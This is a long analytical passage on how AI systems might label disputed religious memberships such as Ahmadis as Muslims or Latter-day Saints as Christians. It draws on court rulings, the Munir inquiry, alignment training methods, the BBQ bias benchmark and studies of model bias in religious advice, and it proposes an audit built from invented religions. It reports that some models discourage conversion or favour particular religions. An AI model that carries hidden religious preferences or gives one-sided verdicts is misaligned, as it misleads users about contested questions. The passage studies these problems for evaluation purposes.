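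Where a church has a hierarchy, courts can defer to it. The bishops of the Serbian Orthodox Church removed and defrocked Dionisije Milivojevich, who led its diocese for the United States and Canada. The Illinois Supreme Court in effect reinstated him because it thought the church had broken its own procedures. In *Serbian Eastern Orthodox Diocese v. Milivojevich* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that civil courts must accept the decision of a hierarchical church's highest tribunal on such matters.

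A developer could follow this approach when a user asks who a church's current bishop is. It doesn't help with contested membership, because the parties don't share a tribunal. The Vatican's 2001 ruling that Latter-day Saint baptisms are invalid settles the matter for Catholic clergy, but Latter-day Saints have never accepted that the Vatican decides who is a Christian. Sunni Islam has no highest tribunal to issue such a ruling.

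The closest American precedent for a default is *Jones v. Wolf* (1979). A Presbyterian congregation in Macon, Georgia, had voted 164 to 94 to leave its denomination, and both factions claimed to be the true congregation. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court allowed states to settle such disputes by "neutral principles of law", which means reading a church's deeds and charters as they would anyone else's. It also said that a state could presume that the majority represents the congregation, as long as the presumption could be rebutted by showing that the church identifies its congregations in some other way.

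So American law permits a default about a religious body's identity if the default is secular and the body can override it. A presumption in favour of the persecuted party could be secular, but the proposed rule gives a religious body no way to override the result. It also isn't obvious which body could have that power when the two parties reject each other's authority.

American law can protect a person's religious belief even when others in the same faith disagree with it. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, left his job when his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Another Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work, and Indiana refused Thomas unemployment benefits. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled for him. Chief Justice Burger wrote that judges are not "arbiters of scriptural interpretation" and that it was beyond their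 competence to say which of the two men understood their faith better. The Court accepted Thomas's account of what his religion required of him, and its reasoning did not depend on whether Witnesses had been persecuted.

The most recent of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Catholic Charities Bureau, Inc. v. Wisconsin Labor and Industry Review Commission* (2025). Wisconsin exempts church-controlled charities from unemployment tax if they operate "primarily for religious purposes". The state's highest court decided that Catholic Charities did not, because it neither sought converts nor limited its services to Catholics. The charity said that Catholic teaching forbids it to do either. Justice Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, quoted an 1872 case's statement that the law "knows no heresy, and is committed to the support of no dogma", and held that Wisconsin had favoured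 religions with different teachings.

Sotomayor distinguished theological tests from secular criteria that happen to affect religions unequally. Persecution is a secular criterion, so this distinction is probably the best support for the rule in American law. As with public reason, though, an AI system that follows the rule still ends up stating who is a Muslim.

The First Amendment restricts governments, so none of these rulings binds a private AI company. They are still useful as a record of what judges learned from trying to decide religious questions, and they would apply more directly if a government agency used the rule.

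### The Alevis and Hurd's critique of protection

In 1995, during a leadership dispute among Bulgaria's Muslims, the government registered a rival of the sitting Chief Mufti, Fikri Hasan, as their leader. In *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found that Bulgaria had violated religious freedom. The court said that, except in very exceptional cases, states have no discretion to decide whether religious beliefs are legitimate, and that favouring one leader of a divided community breaches their duty of neutrality.

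The Alevi case is harder for the rule. Alevis are a large religious minority in Turkey who revere Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, and worship mainly in assembly houses called cemevis. The Turkish state pays for mosques and imams. When more than 200 Alevis asked for comparable support, the government refused, arguing that Alevis are Muslims and that the Muslim place of worship is the mosque. In *İzzettin Doğan and Others v. Turkey* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to 5 that the refusal violated their freedom of religion, and by 16 to 1 that it was discriminatory. The court held that the state could not impose its own account of Alevism on the Alevis, and it did not rule on whether Alevism belongs to Islam.

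Here the powerful party insisted on including the weaker one, and that inclusion caused the harm. As in the Bahá'í case, the rule should follow the persecuted party's own position, but Alevis disagree. Some regard Alevism as the true core of Islam, and others regard it as a separate religion. A developer would have to choose which Alevis to follow, and so would again be ruling on what Alevism is.

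In *Beyond Religious Freedom* (2015), which discusses the Alevis, Northwestern University political scientist Elizabeth Shakman Hurd argues that official protection changes the communities it is supposed to protect. To protect a religious minority, officials need a group with a name, a boundary and leaders who can speak for it. People who describe themselves in those terms gain influence at the expense of those who doubt, mix traditions or see their troubles as a matter of land or class. Conflicts with many causes start to look religious, and neighbours become more sharply divided. Hurd contrasts religion as governments and experts define it with religion as people live it, which is usually less tidy.

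Her critique applies closely to the rule, which can compare two parties only if each has a single position. The Ahmadis have a caliph and a press office, so a developer can easily find out their position. A looser community has no one to speak for all of it, so the developer would probably rely on whichever association was easiest to find online.

Hurd's argument doesn't show that protection should stop, though. Pakistan's Penal Code names Ahmadis, and would still do so if outsiders declined to recognise them as a group. The Alevis who sued wanted recognition and thought the likely changes were worth having. Her argument also counts against defaults that follow the majority, which rely on an official account of a religion too. It is most useful as a warning against treating the best-organised members of a persecuted group as the whole group.

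### Courts that drew the line

Pakistani courts at first refused to exclude Ahmadis. Lau (2005), in *Islam and Fundamental Rights in Pakistan*, describes a 1969 ruling in Lahore that no legal process could determine who is a Muslim unless a right to property or office depended on the answer. The same ruling held that Ahmadis are within Islam, which is hard to reconcile with that principle. In 1978, the Lahore High Court refused to stop Ahmadis from calling their places of worship whatever they liked, noting that no statute gave other Muslims a trademark or copyright in religious terms.

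In *Zaheeruddin v. State* (1993), Pakistan's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion. It voted four to one to uphold the 1984 ordinance that makes it a crime for Ahmadis to call themselves Muslims. The case arose from a complaint about Ahmadis in a bazaar who wore badges bearing the Muslim declaration of faith, according to Minor Matters' *Zaheeruddin v. State*. Justice Abdul Qadeer Chaudhary compared Islamic terms to trade names. He wrote that the Coca-Cola company would not let anyone sell his own product in its bottles, and that nothing prevented the Ahmadis from coining their own religious terms.

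Trademark law protects buyers from mistakes about who made a product. Someone who believes an Ahmadi who calls himself a Muslim is mistaken only if Ahmadis aren't Muslims, which is the point in dispute. Chaudhary could cite the 1974 constitutional amendment, but that shows only what parliament decided. A trademark also needs an owner, and the judgment in effect made the majority the owner of Islam's vocabulary.

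Even Justice Shafiur Rahman's dissent ruled on doctrine, though in the Ahmadis' favour. He would have struck down the bans on their use of "masjid" (mosque) and "azan" (the call to prayer), partly because he found these terms essential to the Ahmadi faith. The US Supreme Court had told judges not to ask questions of this kind.

Chaudhary also claimed that Ahmadis regard themselves as the only true Muslims, and that the two communities therefore can't both be Muslim. Ahmadi leaders have generally denied that they place other Muslims outside Islam. But if a persecuted party did hold such a view, a system that adopted its whole position would classify everyone else as outside the tradition. The rule must therefore cover only the claimant group's own membership and ignore either party's beliefs about anyone else's.

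The judges in this case were Muslims, so "outsiders" doesn't quite describe the problem, which was that one side of a religious dispute controlled the institution that settled it. The same pattern appears in the later case of Mubarik Sani, an Ahmadi who had distributed copies of an Ahmadi commentary on the Quran. Tarar's *The State through Prosecutor General Punjab vs. Mubarik Ahmad Sani and another* recounts how the Supreme Court ordered his release in February 2024 and ruled that July that Ahmadis could practise freely in their homes. Thousands protested, and a leader of a religious party offered 10 million rupees for the chief justice's head. The Court removed the passage about homes in August and discarded both decisions in October, apart from Sani's bail. It had invited ten Islamic organisations to the review hearings, but the Ahmadi community was not a party.

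Ahmad recommends that developers of Islamic chatbots set up advisory boards of jurists. That would improve their competence. But if the excluding group chose all the members, a board could repeat what happened in Sani's case, though without the threats.

In *R (E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), Britain's Supreme Court ruled on a test of who counts as Jewish without deciding whether the boy in the case, M, was Jewish. JFS, an oversubscribed Jewish school in London, gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish. Under Orthodox law, a child's status depends on the mother's. The school turned M away because his mother had converted through a non-Orthodox synagogue. Five of the nine judges held that a test of maternal descent discriminates directly on grounds of ethnic origin.

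After the ruling, the school switched to a test of religious practice, such as synagogue attendance, which a devout convert can pass and a secular Jew may fail. Lord Rodger, dissenting, had predicted a "concocted test" with no basis in Jewish law. This is good evidence for Hurd's argument, because judges who tried hard to avoid theology still changed what a religious school counted as being Jewish. The judges also had a reason to intervene that a chatbot developer lacks, because a boy had lost a school place.

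### The Munir inquiry

If religious scholars agreed on who is a Muslim, a developer could report their answer. After violent protests against Ahmadis led to martial law in Lahore, Pakistan, in 1953, Punjab's government appointed two judges to investigate, and they asked scholars to say who is a Muslim. Their report (Punjab Disturbances Court of Inquiry, 1954) is usually called the Munir Report, after the court's president, Muhammad Munir.

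The judges asked each scholar for the "irreducible minimum conditions" a person must meet to be called a Muslim, according to *Selections from the Munir Report* (1954). Abul Hasanat Qadri, the president of a national body of scholars, gave six, including belief in Muhammad as the last of the prophets. New Age Islam's *Munir Commission Report-24* (2010) reproduces his list. Abul Ala Maududi, who founded the party Jamaat-e-Islami, gave five: belief in the unity of God, the prophets, the revealed books, the angels and the Day of Judgement. Memon quotes Maududi's list approvingly in *Ahmadiyyat or Qadianism! Islam or Apostasy?*, an Ahmadi work, because an Ahmadi could accept every item. Maududi was a leading campaigner against the Ahmadis, so he surely didn't intend his list to include them.

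The judges concluded that "no two learned divines are agreed on this fundamental", as quoted in Al Islam's *The Riots of 1953*. They added that anyone who adopted one scholar's definition would be an unbeliever according to all the others. In their chapter on *Apostasy*, they survey rulings in which Deobandis, Barelvis, Shias and others condemned one another, and find that if every ruling stood, none of these groups would be Muslim.

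The inquiry does not prove that the Ahmadi question is open, though a defender of the rule could cite it as proof. The judges wanted the kind of definition used for a term in grammar, and people often can't supply one for words they use consistently. Few of us could define "game", but we agree that chess is one. The schools that condemned each other disagreed about how to define a Muslim, but they agreed that Ahmadis were not Muslims and had campaigned together to have the state declare this.

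The inquiry does support the competence objection. A developer who gives the creed a weight of 50% is choosing a criterion that specialists couldn't agree on when two judges asked them. The inquiry also weakens any claim that one scholar or school has the standing to set the criterion for everyone.

### Describing a Muslim and judging one

Supporters of the rule can reply that "Muslim" has both a descriptive use, for someone who identifies and lives as one, and a doctrinal use, for someone whose beliefs meet the requirements of Islam. If the rule governs only the descriptive use, it leaves the theology to religious scholars.

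The distinction is sound, but under it the rule would rarely apply. Ahmadis call themselves Muslims, pray, fast and read the Quran, so on the descriptive use they count as Muslims without any comparison of persecution. Likewise, if the creed is left out of the made-up scores for the Latter-day Saints, the other three criteria average 0.73, far above the tie band. Most of the ties came from giving weight to doctrine. A few might remain without it, perhaps among Messianic congregations, which combine Jewish customs with Christian ones. In the other cases, this reply avoids the charge of deciding theology by replacing the rule with something close to self-identification.

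The two uses are also hard to separate in practice. Applying "lives as a Muslim" requires some account of what Muslims do. Ahmadis generally don't pray behind imams who reject their founder, so they avoid most of the world's mosques. Whether someone who does this is living as a Muslim depends on what one thinks of the founder.

Users don't say which sense they mean, either. A Sunni woman who asks a chatbot whether the man she hopes to marry is a Muslim, and mentions that he is an Ahmadi, probably wants to know what her own religious authorities would say, so a descriptive "yes" would badly mislead her. A student writing about Pakistan's population might use almost the same words and want the descriptive answer.

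In Judaism, the descriptive and doctrinal senses overlap even more. Under Orthodox law, a person with a Jewish mother is Jewish whatever they believe, so descent is a doctrinal criterion that looks like a descriptive one. The judges in the JFS case disagreed on this point. Pakistani law removes the distinction by punishing Ahmadis for calling themselves Muslims.

A system can often avoid confusion by making clear which sense of a word it means. For example, "Ahmadis identify as Muslims, and most Muslim authorities do not accept them as such" makes both uses of "Muslim" explicit. But that is an attributed answer, and a system that can give one doesn't need a tie-breaker.

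### Following the majority

Another reply is that every default favours one side. A system that follows most Muslim authorities in saying that Ahmadis aren't Muslims has also answered a theological question, by deferring to the majority. Critics are therefore mistaken if they call the rule presumptuous but accept the majority's answer as neutral. That answer can seem neutral because the majority produced most of what has been written on the question.

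This reply works against anyone who proposes the majority's view as the neutral option, but it is an incomplete argument for the rule. Even if every label takes a side, the persecuted party's side isn't necessarily the right one to take, so the preference still depends on the moral arguments for it. The reply also doesn't work against an attributed answer, which reports who holds each view. Attribution still involves choices, such as whom to mention first, but it doesn't tell anyone that they are wrong about their religion.

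The majority's view also deserves some weight for a reason unrelated to power. Words mean what people use them to mean, so common usage is evidence of how a listener will understand "Muslim", whereas persecution is not. The evidence from usage is often mixed, as the polls on Mormonism showed.

### What the excluding group stands to lose

The excluding group has a legitimate interest in its own boundaries, and would have it even if nobody had ever harmed an Ahmadi. Its position is easy to mistake for plain hostility, especially after an account of Pakistani law.

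For most Muslims, the finality of Muhammad's prophethood is part of what "Muslim" means. If the word also covers people who accept a later prophet, those Muslims lose a short way of saying what they believe. A Christian who considers the Trinity central to the faith is in the same position when a reference work counts Latter-day Saints as Christians without comment. Congregations also need boundaries for practical reasons, such as deciding who may lead prayers, whom members may marry under religious law and who may be buried in their cemetery. For many Jews, the history of forced conversion is another reason to care about these boundaries.

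Chaudhary's judgment contains a reasonable version of this concern. A person who goes to hear a Muslim preacher may want to know whether the preacher accepts a prophet after Muhammad, and he can't learn that from the word "Muslim" alone. But the remedy, up to three years in prison, was disproportionate. The phrase "Ahmadi Muslim" gives him the information without punishing anyone, though many Sunnis object even to that phrase.

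A religious group's interest in defining its boundaries justifies control over its own institutions, but not over the words everyone else uses. If it did, Latter-day Saints would have an equal right to insist that Catholics call them Christians. If a chatbot calls Ahmadis Muslims by default, any mosque can still refuse an Ahmadi imam. A Sunni burial society that uses an AI system to sort applications can also keep its own criteria, because the rule doesn't apply once the society has specified a standpoint.

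## Other defaults, and what AI systems do now

A developer who rejects the rule still needs a default for users who haven't specified a standpoint. There are at least six alternatives, and none involves comparing how much the two groups have suffered.

### Six alternatives to the rule

Under self-identification, a group belongs to a tradition if it says it does. Majority recognition leaves the decision to most of the tradition's members, and official recognition leaves it to a church, court or state. A system could also say who holds each view, or decline to answer. It could guess which standpoint to use from clues such as the user's country, or choose by lottery.

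The table applies each default to three disputes. The first row assumes that all three are tied.

| Default | Ahmadis | Latter-day Saints | Messianic Jews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Muslims in Pakistan, less certain elsewhere | No clear result | Depends on which harms count |
| Self-identification | Muslims | Christians | Practise Judaism |
| Majority or official recognition | Not Muslims | Christians in a US poll, but not to many churches | Don't practise Judaism |
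| Attributed answer | Call themselves Muslims; most Muslim authorities disagree | Call themselves Christians; many churches disagree | Call their religion Judaism; almost all other Jewish bodies disagree |
| Abstention | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Adapting to the setting | Not Muslims for users in Pakistan | Christians for users in Utah | Don't practise Judaism for users in Israel |
| Lottery | Either | Either | Either |

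Self-identification gives the same answer as the rule whenever the claimant group is the more persecuted party. It doesn't depend on a tie or on data about persecution, so neither party gains by exaggerating its suffering. But the excluding group has no say, and the method fails when a group's members disagree about how to classify themselves, as with the Alevis.

A group could also adopt a religion's name to win converts, as some Jewish critics suspect Messianic missions of doing. A partial answer comes from *United States v. Ballard* (1944), in which the Supreme Court held that a jury may not decide whether religious beliefs are true but left room for asking whether people sincerely hold them. A developer could likewise accept a group's description of itself unless there was good evidence that its members didn't believe it.

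Majority recognition depends on whose opinion counts, as the polls on Mormonism showed. Official recognition is easier to look up, but in Pakistan it would mean adopting the classification that the Penal Code enforces against Ahmadis.

Adapting to the setting would often have the same result. Google Maps has done this with disputed borders, showing Kashmir as part of India to users in India and marking the border with a dotted line for users elsewhere. A chatbot that did this with religion would tell an Ahmadi in Lahore that she isn't a Muslim. It would be better to adapt only when the user or the operator has stated a standpoint, as the rule already allows.

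A lottery is a more attractive default than it sounds. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, a lottery is fair because it gives each of them an equal chance. Neither party could improve its odds by claiming persecution. But if a developer drew a label separately for each of 500 Ahmadis in a survey, about 250 would count as Muslims, and any difference between the two halves would be meaningless. A single draw for the whole dataset avoids that. A chatbot that drew again for every user would give different users contradictory answers and, unless it mentioned the lottery, would present a random result as a reasoned one.

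Abstention makes the most sense when a system can't answer reliably. *Sacred or Synthetic?*, by Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, tested six models on rulings from the four main Sunni schools of law. In part of the test, the models were told to reply "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but only 46% of its English answers and 28% of its Arabic answers were fully correct. Gemini and Fanar were better at abstaining. These are older models, but a system that is wrong this often should abstain more. The facts of the Ahmadi question, by contrast, are well known, so "I don't know" would make a disagreement sound like a lack of information.

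*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect a range of values, which resemble some of the defaults here. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers, much like an attributed answer. A "steerable" model takes on a perspective when asked. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as some population does, which amounts to a weighted lottery. A distributional model matching Pew's 2007 poll of Americans would call Mormonism Christian 52% of the time and non-Christian 31% of the time.

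### Where an attributed answer isn't enough

In conversation, an AI system mostly doesn't need a tie-breaker if it says who holds each view. It can also give each side's reasons and mention the relevant law, so the user learns more than they would from a yes or no.

The same approach works when a question presupposes an answer, like the one about the first Muslim to win a Nobel prize in science. The chatbot can say in one sentence that it was Abdus Salam in 1979 if Ahmadis count as Muslims, and Ahmed Zewail in 1999 if they don't. The wording still needs care, since "Ahmadis claim to be Muslims" sounds more sceptical than "Ahmadis identify as Muslims".

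Some tasks leave no room for attribution, most clearly labelling a dataset. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, the study of religious conversion, lists 14 religions. It puts Catholics and two kinds of Protestant under "Christian", but Latter-day Saints under "Minority religions" with Bahá'ís and Jehovah's Witnesses. The three Christian categories come from a Pew survey, and Pew counts Latter-day Saints as Christians. The researchers wanted to include less represented groups and probably didn't mean to rule on doctrine, but anyone who averaged the results under "Christian" would leave out the Latter-day Saints. Allowing two labels per group would have solved the problem, so a tie-breaker is needed only when nobody can change the format.

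Content moderators can decide whether to remove a post denying that Ahmadis are Muslims without taking a view on the question themselves. They can judge the post by whether it threatens Ahmadis or urges people to attack them. If their default is that Ahmadis are Muslims, they might instead remove the post as false. The question is harder to avoid when the category itself is religious. For example, an app store with a section for Islamic apps has to decide whether an Ahmadi edition of the Quran belongs there.

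Suppose instead that an organiser uses an AI system to fill the one Muslim seat on a panel. The rule would make an Ahmadi eligible, but it gives no reason to prefer her to the other Muslims. If she got the seat automatically, a small group would again represent a large one, as in Google's caliph results. A lottery among the eligible candidates works well because the next panel can have a different member.

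An AI system also has to choose which view comes first in a short answer, and a voice assistant may read out only one sentence. A developer could randomise the order or put the more persecuted party's view first. The rule of favouring that party does the least harm here, because an answer that includes both views doesn't tell either party that it is wrong. But if the assistant has time for only one view, putting a party first means leaving the other out.

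### How a preference for vulnerable groups gets into a model

A model could favour persecuted groups in these tasks even if nobody at the company had heard of the rule. One way this could happen is through written principles used in training. In a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares two draft answers against a principle and picks the better one, and developers then train the model on many such choices. The principles Anthropic published in 2023 included one that favoured the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. A principle about persecuted groups would work the same way, and the trained model could go on favouring them without being given the principle again.

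The choice of annotators matters too. Developers often pay people to rate text and then average the ratings. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argued that the average can hide the judgement of the people an offensive text targets. Their system predicts which group a text targets and how individual annotators would rate it, then uses both predictions to estimate how members of that group would rate the text.

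Suppose eight Sunnis and two Ahmadis rate how offensive "Ahmadis are not Muslims" is on a scale from 1 to 5. If the Sunnis all answer 1 and the Ahmadis both answer 5, the average is 1.8 but the targeted group's rating is 5. A model trained on the higher figure would learn to avoid the sentence. "Ahmadis are Muslims" might offend the Sunnis just as much, but software that looks for a targeted group probably wouldn't find one in that sentence. The method could therefore favour the claimant group even if nobody had decided that the dispute was tied. This is an inference, because Fleisig and colleagues studied offensive language, not religious classification.

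A third way is through the training objective. Most training from human feedback uses a single reward model, a formula that predicts which answers people prefer. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that a large group's preferences can then swamp a small group's. They sorted annotators into groups with similar preferences and learned a separate reward for each. They then trained the model to maximise

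the minimum over all groups u of (Rᵤ − βD),

where Rᵤ is the average reward that group u gives the model's answers, D is how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β is the penalty for moving. This is the maximin reasoning that Rawls used, applied to annotators. In their experiments, it raised the minority groups' scores by about a third without making the majority groups' scores worse.

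The table shows how the choice of objective could affect an answer about Ahmadis. The scores are made up and run from 0 to 1. The example assumes that 5% of the annotators are Ahmadis.

| Output | Ahmadis' score | Sunnis' score | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muslims" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| "Not Muslims" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| Attributed answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.6 |

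Training on the average favours "Not Muslims", while worst-group training favours the attributed answer. If only the two labels are available, worst-group training favours "Muslims", as the rule does in Pakistan. But its choice depends on which group is least satisfied, which may not be the more persecuted one. If the Sunnis' score for "Muslims" fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the method would switch to "Not Muslims". A group could win by objecting more strongly, much as it could under the rule by exaggerating its persecution.

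Later work has made these methods easier to use and tested them on more people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) describes a method that needs no separate reward model and gives more weight to the groups the model serves worst. Ali and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and found that training on data that kept the raters' disagreements reduced toxic output more than training on data settled by majority vote. Neither team studied contested membership, so it remains unknown how strongly such training would affect a model's use of a religious label.

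### Why the BBQ benchmark would penalise the rule

A model that had learned to favour vulnerable groups could do badly on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Many of its questions describe two people from different groups and ask which one did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is some version of "unknown", and the other options are the two people. Other versions of the questions add the missing information, which makes one of the two people the correct answer.

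BBQ's bias score for the ambiguous questions is

(1 − a) × (2b/n − 1),

where a is the share of correct answers, n is the number of answers other than "unknown", and b is how many of those n fit the stereotype. A model that always chose the answer favourable to the stereotyped group would have a = 0 and b = 0. Its score would be −1, the strongest possible bias against the stereotype.

BBQ has no questions about who belongs to a religion, but in a membership question written in its format, "Muslim" and "not Muslim" would be equally wrong. That would be fair if the model could have given an attributed answer instead, but not in a real forced choice, where no third option exists. "Unknown" also poorly describes a dispute in which the facts are known, and "disputed" would be better. A developer who trained a model to do well on BBQ might accidentally teach it to say it doesn't know when it should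 say that people disagree.

### The study of advice on religious conversion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, a study of conversion advice dated 21 May 2026, provides the broadest recent evidence on how AI systems treat different religions. It covers 20 models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model received messages from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The study used all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religions, so the 20 models produced 3,640 answers.

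GPT-5.4 rated each answer on a scale from 1 for strong discouragement to 7 for strong encouragement. The researchers chose it from six candidate judges because its ratings were closest to the other judges' consensus. Six people then rated a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4 was within one point of the human consensus in 88% of the paired ratings. That is good agreement, though the sample was small and the human raters seem to have come from the research group. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 20 models tested. The paper is inconsistent about Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that the judge found Gemini's answers more encouraging than people did, then explains why the judge found them less encouraging.

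The researchers compared support for joining each religion with support for leaving it. All 20 models favoured Catholicism. On average, they strongly supported joining it and were roughly neutral about leaving. They also favoured the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism on average, with high support for joining and low support for leaving. But the models disagreed about some religions, and RNS's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports a negative bias towards the Bahá'í faith in Grok and Anthropic's models.

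All 20 models disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join were 67% lower. RNS describes Latter-day Saints as "somewhat disfavored". Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the other models tended to encourage it. Grok 4.20 treated religions the most unequally.

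These results don't look like a preference for persecuted groups. Russia banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisations in 2017 and has imprisoned many members, yet no model favoured the religion. Catholics did best, although their church is the largest in Christianity. The answers may also reflect what the user could lose by converting. When GPT-5.4 advised a Protestant about joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, it warned about shunning and strict limits on dissent. The researchers don't claim every difference is bias, because religions differ in how demanding they are and how readily they accept converts.

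Five of the six authors work at Brigham Young University, a Latter-day Saint institution. The sixth works at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped pay for the study. These affiliations may give them an interest in how AI systems treat the Latter-day Saint faith, one of the 14 religions in the study. That doesn't make the results wrong, and others can check the data.

The data are part of the AllFaith Benchmark, a set of tests from a consortium of four universities. According to RNS, the other three are Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The consortium includes no Muslim university, so it would need outside experts to extend its tests to the Ahmadi dispute. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) describes a second part of the project, with hundreds of ethical questions drawn from ChatGPT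 transcripts and religious communities. Most respondents in a survey of 1,125 Americans expected answers to such questions to include religious perspectives, but nearly all the models left them out. RNS and Baylor both say the researchers tested 14 models, whereas the conversion paper lists 20 models and 14 religions.

The study's prompts ask whether moving from one religion to another is a good idea, and its score measures how much the model encourages the move. The prompts treat the two religions as separate, so the study doesn't test membership disputes. A model could encourage a Protestant to become a Latter-day Saint and still classify Latter-day Saints as non-Christian. The study's 14 religions don't include Ahmadiyya or Messianic Judaism.

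The answers may contain better evidence than the scores. In the exchange about Jehovah's Witnesses, GPT-5.4 wrote that they differ from "historic Protestant Christianity" on the Trinity and other major doctrines, which comes close to a statement about whether they count as Christians. Someone could read the answers given to Protestants and Catholics who were drawn to the Latter-day Saints and count how many describe the move as leaving Christianity.

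### Preferences among Sunni law schools

The benchmark *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a forced choice between tied answers. The four main Sunni schools of law accept one another as valid but sometimes give different rulings. The benchmark includes 800 questions that ask for a ruling without naming a school. Each has four options, one from each school, and the model must reply with a single letter. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time.

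The 26 models varied in which school of Islamic law they favoured. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school about equally often, while GPT-5.1 gave the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. Models built for Arabic leaned towards the Hanafi school, choosing it 32% to 33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that this lean reflects training data from the Gulf, but that is doubtful because the Hanbali school is the main one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

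The paper's claim about statistical significance also needs checking. The paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a significant preference after correction for testing 26 models, with a chi-squared value of 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer for 35.6% of 800 questions, its chi-squared value must be at least 48, which is far more significant. Either that percentage covers fewer questions or one of the figures is wrong. The models probably do differ in which school they prefer.

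The benchmark shows that a model can have a default on a religious question when nobody has asked for one, and that a forced choice can reveal it. It doesn't test a membership dispute, since followers of the four schools regard one another as Muslims, and it leaves out Shia law.

### What developers and the US government require

Developers also publish instructions on contested questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the February 2025 version renews the company's commitment to letting people customise its models and explore ideas without arbitrary restrictions. The blogger thezvi lists that version's instructions and their levels of authority in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. One instruction, "Assume an objective point of view",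 applies at user level, so a user can override it. Another is to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. That would help the woman who asks whether her Ahmadi suitor is a Muslim, because the chatbot could ask whose criteria matter to her.

Those instructions favour attributed answers in conversation. The same list bans hateful content directed at protected groups, but that ban doesn't settle who belongs to a religion.

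Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude models to give balanced information on political questions, represent several perspectives where there is no moral or empirical consensus, and prefer neutral terms. It also recognises that reasonable people disagree about religion. Operators can turn off the balanced treatment of controversial topics, for example to help students practise for a debate.

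Anthropic's list of values for Claude to weigh, which it says is in no particular order, includes "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "Protection of vulnerable groups". In a forced choice, the first supports treating both parties alike and the second could support favouring the more persecuted party, so a model trained on the list might go either way. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but accepts that rules make sense where their absence would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation". That is a good argument for some fixed default on membership, since users and religious bodies could otherwise gain by pressing their claims.

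Anthropic also suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message, then choosing the best response to all of them. If the message is "Are Ahmadis Muslims?", the senders would include Sunnis, Ahmadis, students and journalists. An answer that says who considers Ahmadis Muslims and who doesn't would serve nearly all of them better than a plain yes or no.

The US government restricts which preferences developers may build into the models it buys. In July 2025, Trump (2025) wrote in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* that ideological biases or social agendas can distort a model's accuracy, and singled out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example. That December, Vought (2025) issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that told agencies to require truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in their contracts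 for language models. Developers may not intentionally encode ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

A hidden preference for persecuted groups could easily break that requirement, but one the developer disclosed to users might fall under the exception. The outcome would depend on whether officials regarded the preference as ideological and what they accepted as readily accessible. A hidden default that followed the majority's doctrine could face the same objection. Vought doesn't mention religion, so neither result is certain.

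The guidance covers only models that federal agencies buy, exempts national security systems, and expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. But agencies are already acting on it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the two principles to its purchases.

### An audit that could detect the rule

An auditor outside the company could test whether a model follows the rule by asking it about invented religions and changing one detail at a time. Real disputes make a poor first test, because a model that calls Ahmadis Muslims might be following the rule, Ahmadis' self-identification or its own most common sources.

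1. Write 200 short stories, each about a different invented religion and a group whose membership is in dispute.
2. Give each story three versions, in which the reasons favour membership, oppose it or are balanced. Adjust the balanced version until the model includes the group about half the time.
3. Give each version four endings. In the first, a foreign government persecutes the claimant group, and in the second it persecutes the excluding group. The third mentions no suffering, and in the fourth a flood destroys the claimant group's homes.
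4. Ask the model for a single label, then repeat the test with "disputed" as an extra option.

That makes 12 versions of each story, or 2,400 prompts for each format. The key figure is how much more often the model includes the group when the claimant group is persecuted than when the excluding group is.

| The model's default | Reasons oppose membership | Reasons are balanced | Reasons favour membership |
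|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | No change | Large increase | No change |
| Sympathy for the persecuted in every case | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Self-identification | Always includes | Always includes | Always includes |
| Majority recognition | Always excludes | Always excludes | Always excludes |
| Lottery for ties | No change | No change | No change |

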